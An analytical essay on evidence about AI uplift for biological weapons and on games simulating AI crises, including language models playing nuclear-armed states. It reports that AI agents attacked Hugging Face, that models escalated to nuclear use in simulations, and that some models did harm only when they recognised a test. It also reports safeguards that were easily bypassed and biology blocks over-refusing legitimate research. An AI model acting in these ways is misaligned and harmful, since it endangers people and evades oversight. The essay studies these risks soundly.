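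In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on test questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The best models have since improved. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the full test, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

Strict marking makes the gap look larger than it is. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with four to ten statements each, and an answer must identify all the correct ones. If every question had five statements, and a test-taker had the same independent chance of judging each one correctly, an expert who scored 21.6 per cent would judge about 74 per cent of the statements correctly (0.736^5 ≈ 0.216), and GPT-6.2 Astra would judge about 91 per cent correctly (0.906^5 ≈ 0.61).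 The model is still clearly ahead, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, as they might in a real laboratory.

Many questions in older biology tests are now too easy to distinguish between new models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks, which in theory are more relevant to real risks.

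Zhang and colleagues also tested people, having novices work at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as without it, with a 95 per cent range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

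The study had few participants for so many problems. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with science and programming experience did the coding tasks. The ratio also doesn't show how well anyone did, since a rise in accuracy from 5 to 20 per cent and a rise from 20 to 80 per cent are both fourfold.

### A trial in a real laboratory

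In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience took part in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

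The tasks were harmless but resembled the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got no teaching apart from safety training and a short course on using AI. They had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

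Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on some smaller measures. About 69 per cent of them grew the cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also did it about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks.

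Hong and colleagues later pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

### How much the trial could have missed

In the trial, 5.2 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it, a ratio of 0.79. Only nine people succeeded in total, and two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

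To see how far chance could have moved the ratio, a statistician first calculates the standard error of its logarithm from the number of successes and the size of each group:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.28, in each direction. Because this is a logarithm, dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e*^1.28, or about 3.6, gives a range of roughly 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely.

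Almost all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, so the number of successes matters much more than the number of participants. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the range would be about 0.53 to 1.18, which would rule out a doubling.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the 6.6 per cent rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 per cent. Suppose the trial also had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and someone had thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A negative result should then have lowered their probability of a doubling only from 50 to 40 per cent.

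### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

| Study | Participants | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small groups | Planning an attack | None measurable |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written work on biological threats | 0.25–0.88 points out of ten for accuracy, possibly chance |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
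| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely to succeed (range 0.24–2.62) |

The last two trials used models of about the same age, including o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists. The results may differ because tests on a computer overstate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

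The other explanation is that the models in the laboratory trial were not good enough. If so, the result was out of date soon after it appeared. The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models (*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

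Rodriguez and colleagues looked at a task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials as well as the correct ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people began their final attempt with an approach that could have worked. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

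If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with newer models, which would be the most direct way to find out.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), another group from SecureBio, question how much protection inexperience gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* argues that people confuse basic laboratory skills, which a beginner can often learn in weeks, with expert judgement, which takes years. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells. But very few participants, with or without AI, completed all three core tasks, even with the laboratory and materials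 provided.

Both explanations can be right. Test scores may have exaggerated what a novice could do with AI in 2025, and the trial may understate what a novice could do now. Developers are also trying tests that are closer to laboratory work but quicker than a trial. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two such tests of OpenAI's model. In one, it predicted the results of unpublished experiments, and in the other, it did simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. These tests don't show what a person could do by hand.

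There also seems to be no published laboratory trial of people who already have advanced training. Such a trial would be hard to run, because experienced biologists differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. The few known cases of worrying use suggest that this gap is serious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists, rather than novices, had used Claude for risky biology research, although such research is not the same as a weapons programme.

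### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models acquired several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

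Most of the experts thought models would not match such a team until 2030, but in July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that models had already done so.

The experts may not have believed that the risk was now 1.5 per cent. That figure depended on several abilities, and people who learn that a model has passed a test may decide that the test matters less than they had thought. A later survey offers some support for this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after models had matched the virologists. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though the question also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different mixes of people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

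The later survey also asked people who did not yet know the result of Active Site's trial to predict it. The superforecasters in the table are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of the success rate | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Models passed the knowledge test sooner than experts predicted, but then helped novices in the laboratory less than experts predicted. Virologists made the least accurate predictions about the laboratory trial, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner.

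Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. It was 0.7 per cent for a hypothetical repeat of the study in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 per cent of the others did. A fivefold difference in laboratory success therefore raised the estimated risk much less than fivefold, which is reasonable because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. For a real repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed.

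Researchers can score forecasts about a trial within months, but they will have to wait a very long time to score forecasts of an epidemic. If the yearly risk of such an epidemic is 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 per cent. If the yearly risk is 1.5 per cent, that chance is still 86 per cent, so a decade without one would barely help to show which estimate was better.

### Precaution without proof

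When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters to block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Its safety policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule it out. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor in the decision was that Anthropic had found notable uplift in its own planning trials.

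Anthropic's rule makes sense when the tests are weak, such as a trial with eight to ten people in each group, which would often miss a real effect. Before 2001, the FAA took the opposite approach to suicide hijackings, playing down the danger because it knew of no plot.

Precautions can also hinder useful research, because the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines and treat disease. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also be used to cause harm.

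Anthropic now faces a similar decision about a higher threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two levels of ability. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached only the first level, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the existing biological safeguards on the public version. Anthropic had treated doubt as enough reason to activate stronger protections in 2025, but did not do so in 2026.

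The evidence for the next model, Mythos 5.2, was mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model for up to 16 hours on one of two research problems. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without it. But no team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and graders found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

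The participants' opinions are weak evidence of uplift. In Active Site's trial, people with AI came to think it less useful over the weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The feasibility scores are better evidence. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but he pointed out that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed its decision. He also doubted that this kind of exercise would reveal in advance when a model did cross the threshold.

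## Games and simulations of AI crises

A laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but it can't show what governments and companies would do once an attack had begun. Researchers and officials study that with games, in which either people play ministers and executives or language models play every side. A game's result can come from the players' habits, the designers' rules or something true about the world, and these are easy to confuse.

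### A race between four teams

Intelligence Rising is a game about competition to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to 12 players. The three people who ran the games had also helped to design them.

Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on others. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens using dice and each team's scores for budget and for military, diplomatic and hacking strength. The technology at the top of the tree is AI that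 would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

The facilitators noticed that companies told governments safety mattered but often neglected it in private. Teams constantly stole each other's research. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one of them usually broke the agreement in secret. No team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI held back over safety, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

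Other patterns came largely from the rules. Governments nearly always fell behind the technology, but the designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. American elections disrupted long-term plans, but the rules require an election every second turn.

We can learn more about the players from their refusal to hold back, because they were free to choose otherwise and many of them worked on AI or were training to. But they were also trying to win, and they often made this choice on the last turn, when a player gains nothing by waiting. A real company would still be in business afterward and could benefit from having waited.

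Players also portrayed China's government as steadier than the American one and at least as careful about safety. Most players came from the United States and Europe, so this is evidence of how people there imagine the Chinese government, but very weak evidence of how it would behave.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They relied on the recollections of the three facilitators, who had shared lessons with each other throughout, and only 17 of the 43 games had written notes.

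The game also included an implicit forecast, because its technology tree had to advance at some speed. The designers made it advance faster than they expected AI to, partly to challenge players' assumptions, and by 2024 this speed had proved more accurate than their own estimates, though more by luck than foresight. They had also built the game around giant companies. Start-ups, which went on to make many of the best models, appeared only as occasional shocks, and the rise of open models from companies such as Meta and Mistral was hard to represent.

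### Officials in an invented crisis

RAND's exercises are shorter and focus on a single emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, and the participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. Most of the others were analysts.

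The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have spread through computer systems around the world.

In the first turn, participants most wanted to know who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, they favoured responding forcefully to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If no one controlled the agents, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They therefore looked for measures useful either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but did not know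 which those were or whether the government could do it.

In 2026 RAND Europe ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable open model with few safeguards. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that would do nothing about the open model.

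The officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no assessment of which essential services were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

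RAND has also published results from ten exercises, involving 119 people, about an accidentally released virus that AI had helped to design (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). Rich Girven, one of the report's authors, describes the series as evidence of how human reasoning works, which is a sensible reading because the designers decided that the virus would escape.

### What the companies rehearse

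*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expected it to be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They were mainly concerned about the political reaction. They assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November elections and try to shut down AI quickly, but that divisions in the party, a fragile economy and the spread of open models would make this difficult.

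OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the preparations consist mainly of educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that would follow a disaster. The companies may also rehearse how to stop an attack, but the article describes little of that.

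Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. This forecast came from people who know the technology well, not from an exercise. It will be hard to score unless somebody says in advance how large an event has to be to count as major.

### Comparing the games with 2026

Some of the findings can already be set against real events.

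| Game | Finding | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Officials could not choose a response without knowing who was behind the attack | Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose |
| RAND Europe | Open models leave governments with less leverage | Attackers in the autumn used cheap open models |
| RAND Europe | Governments depend on developers' own risk assessments | The UK AI Security Institute tested leading models itself |
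| Intelligence Rising | No team held back its most advanced AI over safety | OpenAI delayed Astra in August |

Robot Insurgency closely matched the kind of event that later occurred, but was much less accurate about its size. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a few months after the period RAND had chosen, and did little known damage. The designers deserve only modest credit for the match, because people already discussed loss of control as a serious risk. The participants deserve more credit for worrying about attribution, since OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records, which suggests that requiring developers to search their records and report quickly might help more than creating a new team of government investigators.

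The European scenario closely matched how the autumn's attacks were carried out, since criminals did use open models. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. But Anthropic had already reported a large AI-run hacking campaign in November 2025, so the designers needed good information more than foresight. The exercise also assumed a national crisis, whereas British officials said ordinary security measures could have stopped nearly all the attacks they saw.

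The officials' wish for independent testing is harder to weigh. Britain already had the independent testing they lacked, and its institute produced some of the year's most useful evidence. But the institute also helped to organise the exercises, and it would benefit if governments concluded that they need bodies like it.

OpenAI's delay of Astra is only weak evidence against the pattern in Intelligence Rising, because Astra was not at the top of the game's technology tree and OpenAI launched an improved version in mid-November.

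Players in both sets of RAND exercises named things governments should prepare. Britain had similar lists after its pandemic exercises but left much of the work unfinished.

### Language models as heads of state

A researcher can have a language model play a state by giving it a prompt that assigns it a country to lead, describes that country's history, aims and armed forces, and lists recent events. The model writes its reasoning and its moves. A program then works out the consequences of every country's moves and puts them into the next prompt.

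*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each run, one model played all eight fictional countries, which were named after colours and loosely based on real ones, over 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 runs.

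Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A country's escalation score for the day was the sum of its actions' scores.

| Model | Average escalation score, neutral start | Nuclear actions per run: neutral | Invasion | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
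| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |

GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once generated the words "We have it! Let's use it." to justify a nuclear attack. The other four models were ordinary 2023 products that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

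Which models look dangerous depends on whether they are judged by escalation score or by use of nuclear weapons. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest escalation score in the neutral scenario but sometimes used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 scored more than twice as high and never used them. The score adds up actions, so a model that postures constantly can outscore one that does little for days and then launches a missile. The weights also favour positive scores, since it takes six peaceful actions to cancel one non-violent escalation.

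Scores were higher at the end than at the start for every model and scenario, but most of these increases were small enough to be due to chance. A more worrying result is that in some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues could not find a pattern that would have predicted these jumps. A record without nuclear use is also less reassuring than it looks. GPT-4 did not use nuclear weapons in any of its 30 runs, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with nuclear use in up to about 10 per cent of runs, even if the three scenarios are treated as alike.

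### Where the escalation comes from

Tests of newer models have not settled the question. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines how leading models reason in simulated nuclear crises. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, were used in 95 per cent of Payne's simulations. That figure can't be compared directly with the table above because it is a share of simulations, while an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per run could mean one in most runs or 12 in a single run.

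League and Dawson expected to see the same thing in their own game, in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a crisis over a disputed border. They tried three versions:

- The models set their own aims. There was no war, though there were nuclear demonstrations.
- Red also received tactical nuclear weapons. Again there was no war, and this time no demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit instruction to settle the dispute on its own terms. The models used nuclear weapons.

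They suggest that escalation depends on the objectives a game gives its players, rather than on a model's disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who also write about war games, blame the training data, because models learn from a literature that covers threats and deterrence much more than calming a crisis. Rivera and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation in 2024.

The 2024 results partly support both views. Even in the neutral scenario, Rivera and colleagues gave the countries aims that could conflict, and some countries wanted to change the world order, which fits League and Dawson's idea. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had the same aims and list of actions, and only one of them used nuclear weapons. The aims can't explain that difference, so something about the model must matter too.

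League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways. The models had no set goals in the first two versions, and they could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. The obvious next step is to test all four combinations, with and without a goal and with and without a menu. With 30 runs of each combination, researchers would usually detect a rise in nuclear use from 20 to 60 per cent of runs, but with ten they would often miss it.

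Even a well-designed experiment would have to account for models that recognise they are being tested. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the models' actions would have real consequences, and did not mention that the world was simulated. A model from 2026 might well guess that it was. Anthropic's newer models did serious harm in a simulated hacking incident only in runs where they had recognised the simulation. A model that launches a nuclear strike in a game may likewise do so only because it has worked out that nobody will die.

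### Models as advisers and models as stand-ins

How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. If an army plans to take advice from a language model, the model itself needs testing, and if it recommends a nuclear strike in a game, that is a real fault. Such use was already plausible in 2023, when the US Department of Defense was testing five language models in a simulated conflict. But how often the model gives such advice in the game would still be a poor guide to how often it would do so in service, where the prompts would be different.

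It is much harder to justify using a model as a stand-in for people, for instance to predict what a foreign government would do. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than their models were. They also cite Emery (2021), who found that heavily computerised war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. He suggested that players find a decision easier to make when they do not feel its weight. But these comparisons are between different games with different scenarios, and human players are an imperfect standard too. League and Dawson point out that games push players to act, whereas real leaders often prefer to wait.

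The case for using models anyway is that games with people are expensive to repeat. Players differ in background and mood, and umpires in judgement, and few organisers can afford enough games to separate these effects from the one they want to study. With models, a researcher can change one condition, keep the rest fixed and run the game hundreds of times.

Sentinel, a group that prepares for global catastrophes, has built a tool called grim that uses language models to run crisis games. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* explains that a player types an action, one model lists possible outcomes with a weight for each, the program picks one at random using those weights, and another model turns it into a story. Sentinel hopes this will allow five to 100 times as many games. But more games won't make the model's estimates more accurate. If it gives a quarantine a 30 per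 cent chance of working, the quarantine will work in about 300 of 1,000 games, whether or not that estimate is right.

Repeated games are more useful for finding options than for measuring how often things happen. In *Red Kraken*, a cyber game from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an AI agent played China against an American side. It first disrupted the contractors that supply the US military. While the Americans were defending many targets at once, it attacked the unguarded AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. One run was enough to show that this weakness deserves attention.

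### Choosing the scenarios

Running a scenario repeatedly does not help if it is the wrong one, as Britain found after preparing for influenza. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose choosing scenarios for their variety instead of their likelihood. They describe four kinds of threat, including loss of control and AI-assisted biological attack, by three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. That gives eight combinations for each threat. They then ask which government abilities would help in the most scenarios. The method is a response to lists such as the 15 national planning scenarios used in the United States, 12 of which concerned terrorism.

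In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted something similar when they asked for measures that would work whoever was responsible. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, and the researchers supplied the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings per ability. They consider the ranking tentative.

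### Putting a price on an invented disaster

None of these games produces a figure for the cost of a disaster. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose getting one from insurers, using a method the US government already applies to terrorism.

After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a programme under which the government shares insurers' losses from a very large terrorist attack. An insurer first pays a deductible, and the government pays most of the claims above it. If an insurer faces $1 billion in claims, its deductible is $200 million and the government covers 80 per cent of the rest, the insurer pays $360 million and the government pays $640 million.

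To estimate how large such bills could be, the Treasury sends insurers a description of an invented attack each year and asks what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the exact coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud outage lasts. Insurers estimate their losses, and a third party combines the answers and removes the names. For an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants with a large release of radioactive material, the estimated losses were more than $240 billion.

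Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI disasters. The existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They argue that even rough answers would show which disasters are worth the most effort to prevent, and would build expertise before anyone needs it.

The estimates are more than guesses where insurers know something that the scenario's author does not. An insurer has records of which buildings and businesses it covers, where they are and how much it has agreed to pay. Given coordinates and a length of outage, it can calculate a loss from those records. It has reason to be careful because it sets prices with the same methods and loses money if they are wrong. When hundreds of insurers answer separately, the spread of their answers also gives some idea of the uncertainty. The spread would be less informative if they all bought the same software, and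 Moody's, a risk analysis company, is already developing a tool for the task.

The cost of an AI scenario would be harder to estimate than that of a plane crash. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one failure could set off others, perhaps around the world, and that the losses could be far greater than those from most terrorist attacks. But they argue that the damage would often be of a familiar kind, since a power cut costs a factory much the same whether a person or an AI model caused it. This is convincing for the cost of a given power cut, but it doesn't help estimate how far the cuts would spread, which the scenario's writer would have to decide. Hurricane Pam's designers similarly predicted power cuts fairly accurately but far overestimated deaths, which depended on how people behaved.

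The larger gap is the lack of a probability estimate. The Treasury asks what an attack would cost if it happened, but an insurer also needs to know how often to expect one. A $240 billion disaster has an expected cost of $240 million a year if its yearly chance is one in 1,000, and $2.4 billion a year if the chance is one in 100. Insurers' records would not show which probability is right for an AI disaster that has never occurred.

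For this reason I doubt Carpenter and colleagues' claim that the exercise would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. An insurer that has to price a far-fetched scenario will still produce a number, which may make the scenario look more plausible. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that terrorism insurance seemed hopeless in 2001 and is now a thriving business. So insurers can sell the cover, but only a very large attack would show whether their estimates were right.

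Smaller events would provide a quicker test, because cloud services fail and criminals break into companies every year. The Treasury could include a few such incidents among its invented ones, ask insurers to estimate the claims in advance, and compare those estimates with actual claims when something similar occurs. Insurers whose estimates were accurate for a one-day outage would deserve more trust about a week-long one, though they could still be wrong about a disaster that spread in a new way.
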